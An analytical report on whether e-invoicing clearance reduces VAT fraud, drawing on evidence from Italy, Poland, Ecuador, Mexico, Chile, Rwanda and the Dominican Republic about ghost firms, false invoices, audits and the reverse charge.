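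Other changes in 2019 could also have narrowed the gap. Italy replaced its quarterly or half-yearly reports on foreign invoices with monthly ones, which may have led importers to keep better records. In the final version of the paper, reported imports rose while reported exports did not measurably change. The researchers suggest that honest traders took over business from fraudsters, but more complete reporting by importers would produce the same pattern. Two facts count against better reporting as the explanation. The gap for ordinary goods dropped in January, but the first monthly reports weren't due until the end of April. The new reports also covered reverse-charge goods.

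Reverse-charge goods make up only 2% of the observations, and their gap fluctuated more from month to month, so the researchers also compared Italy with Greece, Lithuania, Romania and Slovakia, which had similarly large VAT gaps and no compulsory e-invoicing. By this comparison the ratio fell by 18% rather than 7%. But the gap in those four countries rose slightly after Italy's reform, and the researchers suspect that fraud moved there from Italy. If so, the comparison counts that fraud twice, once as a fall in Italy and once as a rise elsewhere, and the EU as a whole gained less than Italy did.

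The working paper reports signs that fraudsters also switch to similar goods and drive honest traders out of those markets. In the final version, the ratio fell by 19% for goods in the same narrow customs category as reverse-charge goods. Fraudsters may have moved to these close substitutes when Italy extended the reverse charge, and e-invoicing may then have curbed that fraud in 2019. They could have moved on to services, which the trade data don't cover. The study has only one year of data after the reform, so it can't show whether the fall lasted.

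Some invoice fraud continued. Italy told the European Commission that it had identified companies involved in cross-border schemes between late 2019 and 2020, with invoices for about €1 billion of transactions that never took place. The stolen tax would be about €220 million at the standard rate. Italy presented these cases as a benefit of the new data, because the agency had found the companies through the invoices.

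Estimates of missing-trader fraud across the EU are just as uncertain. The working paper cites €50–64 billion a year, but *Developments at EU level for the fight against VAT fraud* (Peeters, 2026) gives €12–32 billion. Peeters works for the Commission's tax department, so the €40–60 billion in the EU's 2025 directive now looks too high.

Despite these problems, clearance probably did reduce the fraud. The gap fell in the month the system became compulsory, mainly for the goods that missing traders could exploit, and the result held against two comparison groups. Clearance may matter more than the invoices' format. Heinemann and Stiller cite a 2019 study by Giannotti and colleagues that found no significant effect on VAT fraud from the growing use of e-invoices across the EU, where most countries did not require clearance.

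### Did Italy's VAT gap fall?

The VAT gap is the difference between the VAT a country should in theory collect and what it does collect, usually given as a share of the theoretical amount. Italy's has fallen considerably since 2019, but it was falling before then too. The table combines two editions of the European Commission's estimates, which Heinemann and Stiller and Il Sole 24 Ore report:

| Year | Italy, 2021 edition | EU average, 2021 edition | Italy, 2025 edition |
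|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 26.5% | 13.4% | |
| 2017 | 23.3% | 12.9% | |
| 2018 | 22.9% | 11.7% | |
| 2019 | 21.3% | 10.9% | 19.3% |
| 2022 | | | 14.5% |
| 2023 | | | 15.0% |
| 2024 (preliminary) | | | 15.3% |

The two Italian columns can't be joined into one series because the Commission revised the 2019 figure by two percentage points between editions. That revision is larger than the fall in the gap in the first year of clearance, which was 1.6 points.

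In that first year, Italy's gap fell by about twice as many points as the EU average. Clearance may not explain the difference, because Italy outperformed the average by much more in 2017, two years before clearance began. Its gap fell by 3.3 points that year, while the average fell by less than half a point. However, firms also had to start sending the agency quarterly invoice data in 2017.

The largest recent fall came later, when Italy's VAT gap dropped from nearly 20% in 2020 to 14.5% in 2022, according to the trade website sharedserviceslink's account of the Commission's 2025 report. The report attributed the fall partly to e-invoicing and the growth of digital payments. Losses also fell across the EU, from €99 billion in 2020 to €61 billion in 2021, according to eucrim's *VAT Gap Report 2023*. Few member states had clearance at the time, so the recovery from the pandemic, or something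 else these countries shared, probably explains part of Italy's improvement.

The VAT gap is a poor measure of fraud because it also includes tax lost to bankruptcies, legal avoidance and honest miscalculations. It can shrink in a year with fewer bankruptcies even if fraudsters steal as much as before. The small rise since 2022 doesn't show that clearance stopped working either. Il Sole 24 Ore links Italy's gap to the economic slowdown and changes in digital payments.

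A country can also have a small VAT gap without clearance. In Portugal, firms report invoices to the tax authority after issuing them. The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Lets About 900 Million Euros of VAT Slip Away* (2026) puts the country's gap at about 4% in 2023, citing the 24 November 2026 edition of the Commission's report. Italy, five years into clearance, had a gap almost four times as large.

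### Did Polish firms receive fewer false invoices?

In Poland, the share of small and medium firms that had come across false invoices apparently fell from 32.8% in 2025 to 25.6% in 2026. The Spider's Web article *Zaczynam doceniać KSeF. Pięknie spada liczba oszustów, mamy dane* (4 December 2026) presents the fall as a reason to appreciate KSeF, Poland's clearance system. The figures come from BIK, the country's credit information bureau, which sells anti-fraud services. BIK's announcement of the results, *Małe i średnie firmy pod presją cyberoszustów* (2026), doesn't mention KSeF.

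The polling firm Keralla Research surveyed 500 small and medium firms for BIK in May 2026 and asked about fraud in the previous 12 months. KSeF became compulsory for most sellers only on 1 April, so it covered at most two of those months.

The survey also covered a different fraud from the one that tax authorities worry about. In the previous year's survey, BIK (2025) described the answer option as false invoices for payment, such as those with a wrong account number, a wrong amount or a sender posing as a supplier. A criminal can still email such an invoice to a Polish firm, and the fraud works if the firm pays without checking KSeF. False invoices can also appear in KSeF itself. Królak (2026), in *Dostałeś fałszywą fakturę w KSeF?*, describes one for more than 4 million złoty that someone issued inside the system.

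The 25.6% may not mean one firm in four. In 2025, only 31.8% of firms said they had experienced fraud or attempted fraud of any kind, which is less than the 32.8% that supposedly encountered false invoices. The 32.8% must therefore be a share of a smaller group, probably firms that someone had tried to defraud. BIK describes a similar figure that way elsewhere in the same report.

If the same is true of both years, the fall almost disappears, because the group of targeted firms grew from 31.8% to about 37.6% of all firms:

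2025: 32.8% × 31.8% = 10.4% of all firms

2026: 25.6% × 37.6% = 9.6% of all firms

The smaller group would also make the results less certain. If BIK surveyed 500 firms in both years and the percentages covered all of them, the 7.2-point fall would exceed the margin of error of about 5.6 points. If they covered only the 160 to 190 firms that had met fraud, the margin would be nearly 10 points, and the fall could be due to chance.

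Some firms may have chosen a different answer. The share that reported someone impersonating a business partner, another company or a bank rose from 21.1% to 34.6%, and a firm that received a fake invoice from someone posing as its supplier could reasonably have chosen either this option or the one about false invoices. The survey results show no sign that fraud as a whole was declining. Of the firms that answered the question about losses, 17% put them at 10,000–100,000 złoty, up from about 11% a year earlier. None of these results can be confidently credited to KSeF. The 2027 survey should be more informative, because KSeF will have been compulsory for most of the period it covers.

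### Has anyone counted forged invoices?

No published study appears to have counted forged invoices before and after a country introduced clearance. The nearest substitutes are official counts of false invoices that inspectors found, such as the Chinese statistics from 2001.

Reported counts of fake invoices have risen in Poland. Poland Insight's *VAT Fraud at Record Levels in 2024* reports that inspectors found nearly 292,000 fake invoices that year, worth 8.71 billion złoty in total. Niezalezna.pl's *Plaga pustych faktur. Gigantyczne nieprawidłowości na 120 mld zł* (2026) gives almost 342,000 for the first half of 2026 alone. The comparison is unreliable, because wGospodarce's *Plaga pustych faktur. To sposób na... dotacje* says the 2026 figure is nearly as high as the total for all of 2024, which would put the 2024 total above 292,000.

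Even consistent figures wouldn't show that fraud increased as KSeF came in. Inspectors find more fraudulent invoices when they have better data, so clearance can raise the count while fraud falls. They also find invoices long after they were issued. Of those found in 2024, about 86,000 dated from 2023 and slightly fewer from 2022. The Polish counts also don't separate forged invoices from authentic ones for sales that never happened.

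A proper count would need a random sample. For example, a tax authority could select 10,000 credit claims from the year before clearance and 10,000 from a year after it. It would ask each named seller whether it had issued the invoice, which would expose forgeries. It would then check whether the goods had arrived, which would expose false invoices from ghost firms. Suppose it found 50 forgeries and 50 ghost-firm invoices before clearance, but no forgeries and 100 ghost-firm invoices afterwards. Clearance would have ended forgery in VAT claims without reducing the number of false claims. Forgeries should fall close to zero under clearance, but it is not known how many forgers switch to ghost firms.

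## How do false invoices get through?

A false invoice can get through clearance if a registered firm, such as a ghost firm, issues it for a sale that never happened. Mexico and Chile require e-invoices, yet their tax authorities still identify hundreds or thousands of such issuers a year.

### Who uses ghost firms?

The most detailed evidence comes from Ecuador, whose tax authority began a campaign against ghost firms in 2016. Officials drew up a list of candidates from audits, whistle-blowers and tax records. They looked especially for firms that had declared little or no income although other businesses reported large purchases from them. They then tried to contact each candidate by email and at its registered address, published the names of those they could not reach, and removed any that proved they existed. About 7% of the candidates dropped out, which left 811 ghost firms.

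*Ghosting the Tax Authority* (Carrillo, Donaldson and colleagues, 2023) combined that list with tax records of who had bought from whom. In 2015, 4.7% of the firms that could have used one of these ghosts did so. Ghost invoices made up an average of 14.1% of those firms' purchases by value. From 2010 to 2015, firms reported $2.1 billion of purchases from the ghosts. The true total was probably higher, because some ghosts may have disappeared before the authority drew up its list.

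The ghost firms' customers were mostly established businesses. Their median annual revenue was $568,000, against $107,000 for other firms, and they were three times as likely to export. Exporters can often get VAT refunded in cash, so a false credit is more useful to them. An earlier study by Waseem, which Carrillo and colleagues cite, found that exporters claimed most of the ghost-firm deductions in Pakistan. In Ecuador, the benefits went largely to the rich. Relative to personal income, ghost purchases were almost 36 times as high among the top 1% of earners as among the bottom 80%.

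The same customers' purchases from ghosts and from ordinary suppliers looked very different:

| | Purchases from ghost firms | Purchases from other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Number in December, compared with an average month from January to June | More than double | About 6% higher |
| Share that were exact multiples of $500 before VAT | 6.5% | 0.7% |
| Amounts around $5,000 including VAT | Many just below, very few above | No obvious break |

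The December peak suggests that firms waited until they knew their profit for the year and then bought enough invoices to reduce it. The break at $5,000 is related to a rule that Ecuadorian firms had to pay larger amounts by transfer, cheque or card. A false purchase above the limit therefore required real money to reach a traceable bank account. Below it, a firm could report a purchase without paying the stated amount.

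Some of the goods may have been real. An unregistered dealer might deliver steel to a builder and hand over a ghost firm's invoice because it can't issue one itself. Carrillo and colleagues doubt that this explains their results, since genuine purchases shouldn't bunch in this way. The $5,000 break is weaker evidence against this explanation than the other two patterns, because an unregistered dealer would also prefer cash. But the dealer would have no obvious reason to sell twice as much in December or to charge round sums.

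Ten of the 811 ghost firms issued a quarter of all the ghost invoices, and the busiest tenth issued more than half.

To claim these deductions, firms had to give the tax authority a valid invoice number for each purchase, so they couldn't just invent an invoice. The study still doesn't test full clearance. It also doesn't compare its results with a period before firms needed valid numbers, so it can't show whether the requirement led forgers to switch to ghost firms.

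### How did Ecuador get some of the money back?

Ghost firms can vanish and reappear under a new name, so the Ecuadorian tax authority pursued their customers, which had premises, staff and bank accounts. From July 2016 it emailed companies to say it had found ghost purchases in their past returns. They had ten working days to submit corrected returns and pay the extra tax, with interest and fines.

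Carrillo and colleagues examined 2,382 of these notices, sent to 1,589 companies. About a quarter of the notices led to a corrected return claiming lower costs within 90 days. The 460 companies that responded reported another $20.6 million in income tax, 81% more than they had originally declared. The average increase was more than $44,000 per company. Sending the notices cost almost nothing, but the authority had already done the work of identifying the ghosts.

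Without a control group, the researchers compared each company's corrected return with its original one. This is reasonable because companies rarely cut their past deductions without a notice. The size of the corrections also suggests that the notices caused them. For every dollar of ghost purchases in a notice, companies that responded removed 98 cents of reported costs. Some also raised other reported costs, so the net reduction was 72 cents.

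The $20.6 million is the tax that companies declared, and they may not have paid all of it. Most companies never corrected their returns. Some may not have seen the email, and others may have guessed that the authority couldn't pursue everyone.

### How many false invoices do Mexico and Chile find?

Mexican firms need a digital seal, an electronic signing credential, to issue invoices. The tax authority, SAT, publishes the names of firms it has found using their seals to invoice for simulated transactions. It had listed 903 firms in 2026 by 12 June, according to *El SAT intensifica su lucha contra antifactureras* (Patiño, 2026). It had listed no more than 500 in any previous year since 2021, but about 3,000 in 2017. It had also restricted the seals of another 7,300 taxpayers.

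An adviser to Mexico's institute of public accountants told reporters that SAT had listed about 300 firms in the previous three months. The firms had no staff, assets or infrastructure to supply what they invoiced, and inspectors couldn't find them.

As with the Polish counts, a rise may only reflect better detection. Patiño attributes the 2026 rise to the authority's stronger powers and better tools.

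SAT can also act faster now that reforms let it investigate and block a suspected issuer within 24 days, according to El Imparcial's *El SAT detectó 289 contribuyentes por presunto uso de facturas falsas* (2026). This limits how long a ghost company can trade once SAT suspects it, but the invoices it has issued by then are already in its customers' accounts.

Mexico cancels the tax effect of those invoices afterwards. The law firm Foley explains in *Recent SAT Publications on Fraudulent CFDIs* (2026) that when SAT names a firm after one of its new express inspections, every invoice from that firm counts as false and loses its tax effect for the recipient. A builder could therefore claim a credit in March on an invoice the system had accepted, then learn in August that the invoice has no tax effect.

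Some of the customers may have bought something real. In November 2026 SAT added another 92 firms to its blacklist, including petrol stations, builders and accounting offices, according to El Imparcial's *SAT incluyó en su lista negra a 92 empresas* (2026). Freelancers and small businesses that had used these firms had to correct their tax returns or risk losing the seals they needed to send invoices.

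Chile publishes wider counts. Its tax agency looks for "aggressive" issuers, a category made up largely of firms that invoice for fictitious transactions, and for the recipients of their invoices. The figures for 2023 come from Frigolett (2024), in *Discurso Cuenta Pública 2024*, a speech by the agency's director, and the later ones from Servicio de Impuestos Internos' *Cuenta Pública 2026* (2026), the agency's annual report:

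| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuers identified | 13,746 | 13,808 | 18,060 |
| Recipients identified | 56,729 | 60,582 | 81,720 |
| Improper VAT credit prevented (billion pesos) | – | 118 | 189.4 |

The amount for 2025 is about $200 million. The agency attributes the increase to better data analysis. Still, the figures show that thousands of firms in an established e-invoicing system were issuing invoices that the agency considered false.

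Frigolett called the share of firms involved low, at 1.67% of issuers and 0.45% of recipients. The second percentage is misleading because it implies a total of about 12.6 million recipients, which is far more than the number of businesses in Chile and must include many ordinary consumers. Chilean firms filed 20.4 million monthly VAT returns in 2025, or about 1.7 million a month. If most of the 81,720 recipients of false invoices were among those firms, they made up nearly 5% of them, similar to the share of Ecuadorian firms that used ghosts. Some of these recipients may not have claimed a credit, and some may have been deceived.

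The agency's software automatically restricted the number of invoices that risky firms could issue, but Frigolett said in 2024 that the law did not allow a complete block. The 2026 report lists blocks among the agency's measures but does not specify their extent.

One Chilean case shows how long such a scheme can last. In December 2023, the finance ministry announced that an investigation had led to 55 arrests over 100,000 false invoices (Ministerio de Hacienda, 2023). It estimated the loss at 240 billion pesos, about $270 million, and called the case the largest tax fraud in the country's history. The finance minister said the suspects had spent years creating companies solely to issue false invoices. According to Sepúlveda's *Los detalles de las operaciones del ‘Clan Canessa’*, the group that allegedly led the fraud operated from 2014 to 2020 and used 16 fake companies.

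A second investigation, the Giff case, concerns 103 taxpayers who allegedly sent false invoices to about 4,900 recipients. Semanario Local reports that Camila Musante, who chaired a parliamentary inquiry into the frauds, criticised the tax agency. She also said that e-invoicing, one-day company registration and online tax addresses were good measures but had created the conditions for such schemes. E-invoicing presumably made it easier for ghost firms to issue invoices, as it did for honest ones.

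### Why did KSeF accept a false invoice for 4.3 million złoty?

In June 2026 an invoice for 4,304,388 złoty appeared in Poland's KSeF. The two named buyers were the company behind the YouTube channel Kanał Zero and the law firm of the politician Sławomir Mentzen. Rzeczpospolita's *„Na takie prowokacje się nie damy”* (2026) reports that the invoice listed 500 logistics services and 36,974 transport services. The named seller was a transport company formed that April from an older partnership.

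Krzysztof Stanowski, who runs Kanał Zero, said he didn't know the seller and had never bought anything from it. He called the invoice a provocation meant to suggest a financial link between his channel and Mentzen. His staff phoned the man behind the invoice, who refused to withdraw it and insisted it had been paid. Królak mentions other theories, including a joke, a mistake and a stunt by Stanowski to discredit KSeF.

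KSeF worked as its designers intended. It checks the technical form of the file and delivers the invoice to whichever tax number the seller enters for the buyer. Nobody has to authorise the use of that number. Radosław Żuk, a tax adviser quoted by Królak, explains that the buyer can neither accept nor refuse an invoice. Legally, the seller has issued and delivered the invoice as soon as KSeF assigns it a number, even if the buyer has never heard of it.

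Pranksters have used the same weakness in shops. A customer asks for an invoice and gives the tax number of the prime minister's office, which then receives a bill for condoms from a petrol station. The number is easy to find in a public register, and the cashier doesn't check whether the customer is allowed to buy on the office's behalf. The seller is honest and the sale is real, but the named buyer took no part in it.

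The law treats KSeF invoices as authentic, though their contents may be false. Rzeczpospolita's *KSeF nie chroni przed pustymi fakturami* (2026) explains that the system guarantees an invoice's origin and integrity, but the buyer must still check that the transaction took place. Professor Witold Modzelewski makes the same point in the title of *KSeF potwierdza "autentyczność pochodzenia" także fałszywych faktur* (KSeF also confirms the "authenticity of origin" of false invoices). He describes at least two schools of thought about what an accountant should do after downloading a false invoice.

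Piotr Juszczyk, a tax adviser quoted by Królak, advises firms never to enter a false invoice in the accounts or claim VAT on it. That is easy with a bill for 4.3 million złoty that nobody recognises, but a firm could miss a false invoice for 300 złoty among hundreds of real ones. Rzeczpospolita warns that KSeF has increased the risk of firms recording invoices for transactions that never happened.

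Firms can report a scam invoice in KSeF's taxpayer app. Szulc (2026), in *Błędne zgłoszenie oszustwa w KSeF może być problemem dla kontrahenta*, warns that reporting a genuine supplier by mistake may expose that supplier to checks by the tax office.

Traceability makes pranks expensive. Królak writes that whoever issued the June invoice could owe about 800,000 złoty in VAT, plus a penalty of up to the same amount. That should deter anyone with assets to lose, but not a ghost firm, which expects never to pay.

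Niezalezna.pl reports that 1% of the fictitious invoices Polish inspectors found in the first half of 2026 were dated that year. Twenty-four firms issued these roughly 3,500 invoices. Inspectors may not yet have checked most of the year's invoices, so it is too early to judge KSeF's effect.

False invoices are also useful outside the tax system. Polish officials have found people using them to account for misspent grants and to claim health-service refunds for medicine ingredients that nobody bought. Criminal groups have used them to make bank transfers look legitimate. Clearance could make such claims more persuasive if a grant office takes a KSeF number as proof that the purchase happened.

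### What can firms hide without a false invoice?

Many business costs don't come with a supplier's invoice, and firms can exaggerate those instead. In *Dodging the Taxman*, Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal studied Ecuadorian firms after the tax authority notified them that their reported revenues were too low. The firms reported more revenue, but for each extra dollar of it they also reported an extra 96 cents of costs.

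Suppose profits are taxed at 25% and the authority finds that a merchant left out a 10,000 sale. If the merchant corrects only its revenue, it owes another 2,500. If it also reports 9,600 more in costs, its taxable profit rises by 400 and it owes only another 100.

The notices about ghost firms worked much better, probably because they challenged costs directly. Even then, companies reported higher labour, inventory and financial costs, which won back about a quarter of what they had given up. Clearance makes it harder to invent a purchase of steel, but a firm draws up its own payroll and counts its own stock. Overstating these costs mainly reduces revenue from taxes on profits, since wages and interest don't normally bring a VAT credit.

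Firms can also leave sales out altogether, as Ugandan firms apparently did when they could no longer exaggerate their purchases. Chile still relies on inspectors to find such sales. In 2025 they carried out 467,860 field checks, about twice as many as the year before, focusing on shops, street markets and lorries carrying goods. The tax agency recorded 14,663 violations, up from 9,181, and closed businesses 5,879 times, usually for two days. It believes the checks encourage businesses to issue proper tax documents, although its report doesn't give the number of violations that involved missing documents.

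### Whose name is on the ghost firm?

An investigator who traces a false invoice to the firm that issued it may find that the firm's official owner had their identity stolen. According to Carrillo and colleagues, the official owners of ghost firms may be victims of identity theft, dead people or shell companies.

If a criminal registers a company in a stranger's name, the company gets a genuine tax number and can issue authentic invoices. Clearance can't detect this, because it relies on the tax register to establish which firms exist. The signature or login correctly identifies the company, but the company's registration names the stranger instead of the criminal.

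The weak point has therefore moved from the invoice to the registration of companies. Without a ghost firm, a forger needs a new fake for every false purchase, but a single registration under a false identity lets them issue authentic invoices until someone shuts the company down. A tax authority that accepts a scan of an identity card at registration is again judging documents by their appearance, at the stage where a mistake does the most damage.

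The Ecuadorian, Mexican, Chilean and Polish figures don't show how many ghost firms used stolen identities. Some owners lend their names for money and may later claim to be victims, so they are hard to tell apart from people whose identities were stolen.

### Can a criminal steal or break a signing key?

A stolen key or login also lets a criminal issue invoices that pass every technical check. The official counts don't separate these invoices from those that ghost firms issue with their own keys, so the scale of the problem is unknown.

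The damage from a stolen signing key depends on whose key it is. A thief with a merchant's key can forge invoices only in that merchant's name. If someone copied the key that India's portal uses to sign QR codes, they could put a valid-looking code on an invoice from any firm in the country. Looking up the invoice in the portal's records would still expose the forgery, because the invoice would have no entry there.

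Breaking an RSA key means splitting its public number *n* into its two prime factors. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, 2026) reports that Stephen Weis of Anthropic used the company's AI model, Claude, to factor a 270-digit (896-bit) RSA number in September 2026. The public record had stood at 829 bits from 2020 until that month. AI coding agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors. Weis said that many organisations with large fleets of these processors could now break 1,024-bit keys.

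Properly made signatures are still far out of reach of this method. NIST's standard requires RSA keys of at least 2,048 bits, and the difficulty grows quickly with length. The usual formula for the method behind these records, the number field sieve, gives a rough idea:

| Length of *n* | Approximate work, compared with 896 bits |
|---|---|
| 1,024 bits | 30 times |
| 2,048 bits | 35 billion times |

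Old records are more vulnerable to forgery. If a firm signed its invoices with a 1,024-bit key fifteen years ago, someone who breaks that key today can sign a new file and give it an old date. The file would pass a signature check, but comparing it with a register of the original invoices would expose the forgery. This is a good reason to keep the register even when every record is signed.

To forge a current invoice, a criminal would find it much easier to copy a key from a badly protected computer, or to pay an employee who has access to it, than to work out the key by computation. A longer key doesn't prevent copying or bribery.

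### Does AI make ghost firms cheaper?

AI probably makes some of ghost firms' paperwork cheaper, but there is little evidence so far that this has led to more ghost firms. The number of false-invoice issuers identified in Chile and Mexico rose as AI models improved, but officials and reporters there attribute the increases to better detection and stronger powers. The counts don't record whether an issuer used AI.

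Ghost firms also did well without generative AI. The Ecuadorian records end in 2015, and the group behind Chile's largest fraud allegedly stopped in 2020, before image and text generators could produce convincing business documents. The cost of producing paperwork at the time didn't prevent the fraud in either country.

AI could help criminals most when they register a ghost firm. Financial companies reportedly accepted fake identity documents from OnlyFake, and a registrar that relies on similar images could make the same mistake. This is an inference from other institutions, not a documented case of someone creating a ghost firm with AI-generated papers. Where a founder must log in with an official digital identity, a better fake image wouldn't help, because the criminal would need to steal or borrow a real person's login.

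AI could also produce the contracts, delivery notes and emails that an auditor asks to see. Chauhan estimates that an email thread takes ten minutes to produce, which suggests that this is already easy. But most of the ghost firms that tax authorities catch don't try to defend themselves. Of the 92 firms that Mexico listed in November 2026, 76 never answered SAT's notice, and the other 16 answered but failed to prove that their transactions were real. Nobody could reach the Ecuadorian ghost firms either.

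Ghost firms may leave notices unanswered for at least two reasons. If they stay silent because a credible defence takes too much work, AI should lead more of them to reply, and tax authorities that treat silence as a warning sign will miss some. If they stay silent because no document would convince officials who have found their address empty, making documents easier to produce will make little difference. The share of suspected firms that answer their notices would help show which explanation is right, and Mexico already publishes the figures needed to calculate it for some of its lists.

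A more speculative worry is that AI agents could run many small ghost firms at once, answering emails and filing plausible tax returns for each. In Ecuador, ten firms issued a quarter of the ghost invoices, so officials could stop much of the trade by finding a few big issuers. The same volume spread over thousands of small firms would be harder to spot. Each firm would still need a registered owner and customers willing to use its invoices, and AI is much less help in finding those.

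## What closes the gaps that authentication leaves?

A ghost firm's invoice may have no detectable flaw, but the firm itself usually behaves oddly. Tax authorities therefore still need to look for signs of fraud, but in trading that makes no business sense rather than in a wrong font or a retouched total. They can also limit the damage without identifying a particular fraud, for example by restricting how many invoices a suspicious firm may issue or by changing who pays the VAT.

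### How can a computer recognise a ghost firm?

Suppose a two-month-old company in Italy declares steel sales of 5,000,000 and purchases of 4,980,000. It owes 4,400 in VAT on the 20,000 difference, while its customers claim credits of 1,100,000. It has no employees, and it bought all its steel from companies registered in the same week it was. Few real steel merchants fit this pattern, even though every invoice may be authentic and correctly calculated.

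Clearance makes fraud harder because the tax office receives records from a firm's suppliers as well as from the firm itself. Someone who forges a bank statement controls everything on the page, but the owner of a ghost firm can't make real suppliers report sales to it. The owner can set up more ghost firms to act as suppliers, but the tax office's records will then show a cluster of new companies that trade mostly with each other.

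In 2018 Mittal, Reich and Mahajan trained a machine-learning model on VAT returns from Delhi to recognise these firms. Inspectors had caught some bogus firms, but the researchers, like any tax authority, could not assume that the rest were honest. A model trained as if every uncaught firm were honest may learn to repeat the inspectors' past choices. Its accuracy is also hard to measure, because a flagged firm with a clean record could be a false alarm or a bogus firm that nobody has caught yet.

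The same three researchers and Barwahwala later tested a model in the field in India. Inspectors visited the firms it flagged, except for a randomly chosen comparison group. The model was good at identifying firms that didn't exist, but the inspections did not significantly increase the number of registrations cancelled or the tax recovered, partly because the model fitted poorly into the tax department's procedures. Identifying ghost firms is of little use unless someone closes them before their customers claim the credits.

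False alarms are a problem here too, since ghost firms are rare and an honest new importer can also have few staff and fast-growing sales.

### Why do mismatched records prove so little?

The simplest warning sign is a purchase that doesn't match the seller's records. But many mismatches are honest mistakes, as in Uganda, where buyers' and sellers' figures disagreed 79% of the time.

A tax office can't investigate every mismatch when so many have innocent causes. In an invented example, 10,000 pairs of firms trade in a month and 7,900 have mismatched records, of which 400 involve fraud. If inspectors choose 100 mismatches at random, they will find about five frauds. Starting with the largest differences should help, but a misplaced decimal point can also produce a very large difference.

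Comparing totals over several months removes some of the false mismatches. If the merchant records a sale in March and the builder records it in April, both months show a mismatch but the two-month totals agree. A sale that the merchant never declares will still be missing from the merchant's total.

The shared file that clearance creates removes more of the noise, but only if the tax return uses it. If the builder still types its purchases into the return by hand, it can make mistakes or add purchases that never happened.

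### What did Rwanda gain from combining e-invoicing with audits?

Rwanda made e-invoicing compulsory for VAT-registered firms in 2013, and the revenue authority received a record of each sale. But the system didn't fill in VAT returns automatically, so firms could still exaggerate the VAT they had paid on purchases.

*E-invoicing, tax audits and VAT compliance* (Kotsogiannis, Salvadori and colleagues, 2025) follows 4,897 firms that filed VAT returns every year from 2012 to 2019. Some adopted e-invoicing sooner than others, and the tax authority audited some of them between 2013 and 2017. The study uses difference-in-differences to compare these firms with others that never adopted e-invoicing or were never audited. Because the authority prefers to audit suspicious firms, the study matches firms on the risk score the authority uses to select them.

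In simplified form, their equation is:

VAT declared = *β*₁ × audited + *β*₂ × e-invoicing + *β*₃ × (audited × e-invoicing) + firm effect + year effect

*β*₃ measures how much the two together add beyond the sum of their separate effects.

| | Change in the VAT a firm declared per year |
|---|---|
| E-invoicing without an audit | +$5,700 |
| An audit without e-invoicing | +$6,700* |
| Extra effect of having both (*β*₃) | +$26,700 |
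| Total for a firm with both | About +$39,000 |

*Too uncertain to distinguish from no change.

For a firm that already used e-invoicing, an audit therefore raised the VAT it declared in later returns by $33,400 a year, excluding money that auditors recovered for past years. This is a large increase compared with the $31,700 a year that the average firm in the sample declared, although audited firms tended to be bigger than average.

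E-invoicing doesn't seem to have helped auditors find a larger share of hidden sales. On average, they found that firms with e-invoicing had failed to declare about 28% of their taxable sales, compared with 29% for firms without it. But after an audit, firms with e-invoicing reported about $33,900 less VAT on purchases, while those without it reported no less than before. Kotsogiannis and colleagues suggest that the audit showed firms that the tax authority had their data and was using it.

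The reason e-invoicing achieved so little by itself is less clear. The working-paper version of *E-invoicing, Tax Audits and VAT Compliance* (Kotsogiannis, Salvadori and colleagues, 2024) concluded that firms seemed to adjust their expenses to keep their VAT payments low. The published version has the same estimates but omits that conclusion. After adopting e-invoicing, firms reported $17,700 more VAT on sales and $6,100 more on purchases, but the increase on purchases could be due to chance. The estimates are also inconsistent, because the difference between these two figures, $11,600, is about twice the estimated net increase. The exact amounts are therefore less reliable than the general pattern.

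The extra effect of combining the two measures is also only weakly significant, and firms partly chose when to adopt e-invoicing. The sample covers only 15% of the firms in the records because it excludes any that didn't file every year. It therefore misses ghost firms that open and soon vanish. The results are more relevant to established businesses that might buy false invoices, the kind that Ecuador's tax authority pursued with its notices.

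The type of audit also matters. Kotsogiannis and colleagues cite a study of VAT audits in Pakistan, which mostly checked for mechanical violations. The audits uncovered substantial evasion but didn't deter firms from evading later. In earlier work on Rwanda's corporate income tax, the same team found that thorough audits improved later compliance while narrower ones made it worse, perhaps because firms learn from a limited check what the authority can't see.

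### Can a tax authority ration invoices?

Audits usually happen after false invoices have been issued. An authority can act earlier by limiting how many invoices a firm may issue.

Firms in the Dominican Republic need the tax authority to authorise their invoice numbers. A reform made the authority examine each firm's compliance history more closely before authorising the numbers. Firms became better at filing returns, paying on time and reporting the required information, and these improvements lasted, but the tax they reported rose only modestly.

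Rationing invoice numbers gives a firm an immediate reason to comply, even if an audit is unlikely. If the merchant runs out of numbers and can't get another batch, it can't give the builder an invoice that supports a tax deduction, and the builder may buy its steel elsewhere.

Authorising invoice numbers can work with paper invoices because the authority needs only a list of the numbers it has granted to each firm. A forger can print an unauthorised number, but checking it against the list will expose it. A ghost firm can use its authorised numbers for false invoices, but only as many as the authority granted it.

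A ghost firm that writes invoices for 10,000 each could invoice for 50 million before anyone investigates if it has 5,000 invoice numbers, but for only 500,000 if it has 50. It could get round this by writing 1 million on each invoice, so a limit on the number of invoices works best together with a limit on their value, such as China's monthly cap. Either limit can also hold back honest new firms, which have no compliance history.

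The Dominican authority still rations both paper and electronic invoice numbers. According to VATupdate, it considers a firm's registered activity, volume of business, compliance and risk. Numbers authorised for 2024 became invalid if firms hadn't used them by the end of 2025, which stops firms from building up a large stock.

The evidence for e-invoicing itself is weaker in the Dominican Republic. A comparison of Dominican firms from 2019 to 2023 found that those using e-invoices paid more VAT than similar firms in all four versions of the analysis, but the difference was statistically significant in only one, and only at the lenient 10% level. Together, the two studies suggest that an authority can improve compliance by controlling who issues invoices, even on paper, but they don't prove that rationing works better than e-invoicing, because they measured different outcomes.

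### Does the reverse charge remove the reason to cheat?

Under the reverse charge, the buyer accounts for the VAT instead of the seller. Suppose a missing trader imports phones for 100,000 and sells them to an Italian shop at the same price before VAT. Under the ordinary rules, the shop pays the trader 122,000 and claims a credit of 22,000, while the trader disappears with the 22,000 it owes the state.

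Under the reverse charge, the shop pays the trader only 100,000, so the trader never receives the 22,000 in VAT. The shop enters the 22,000 in its return as VAT due and deducts the same amount as a credit, so the two cancel out.

The disadvantage of the reverse charge is that the state collects all the VAT at the last stage. If the shop sells the phones to households for 150,000 before VAT, the total due is 33,000. Under the ordinary rules, an honest importer would pay 22,000 of this and the shop 11,000. If the shop hides both the purchase and the sale, the state loses 11,000 under those rules but the full 33,000 under the reverse charge.

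A false invoice can also remain useful under the reverse charge, because an invented purchase still reduces the buyer's taxable profit.

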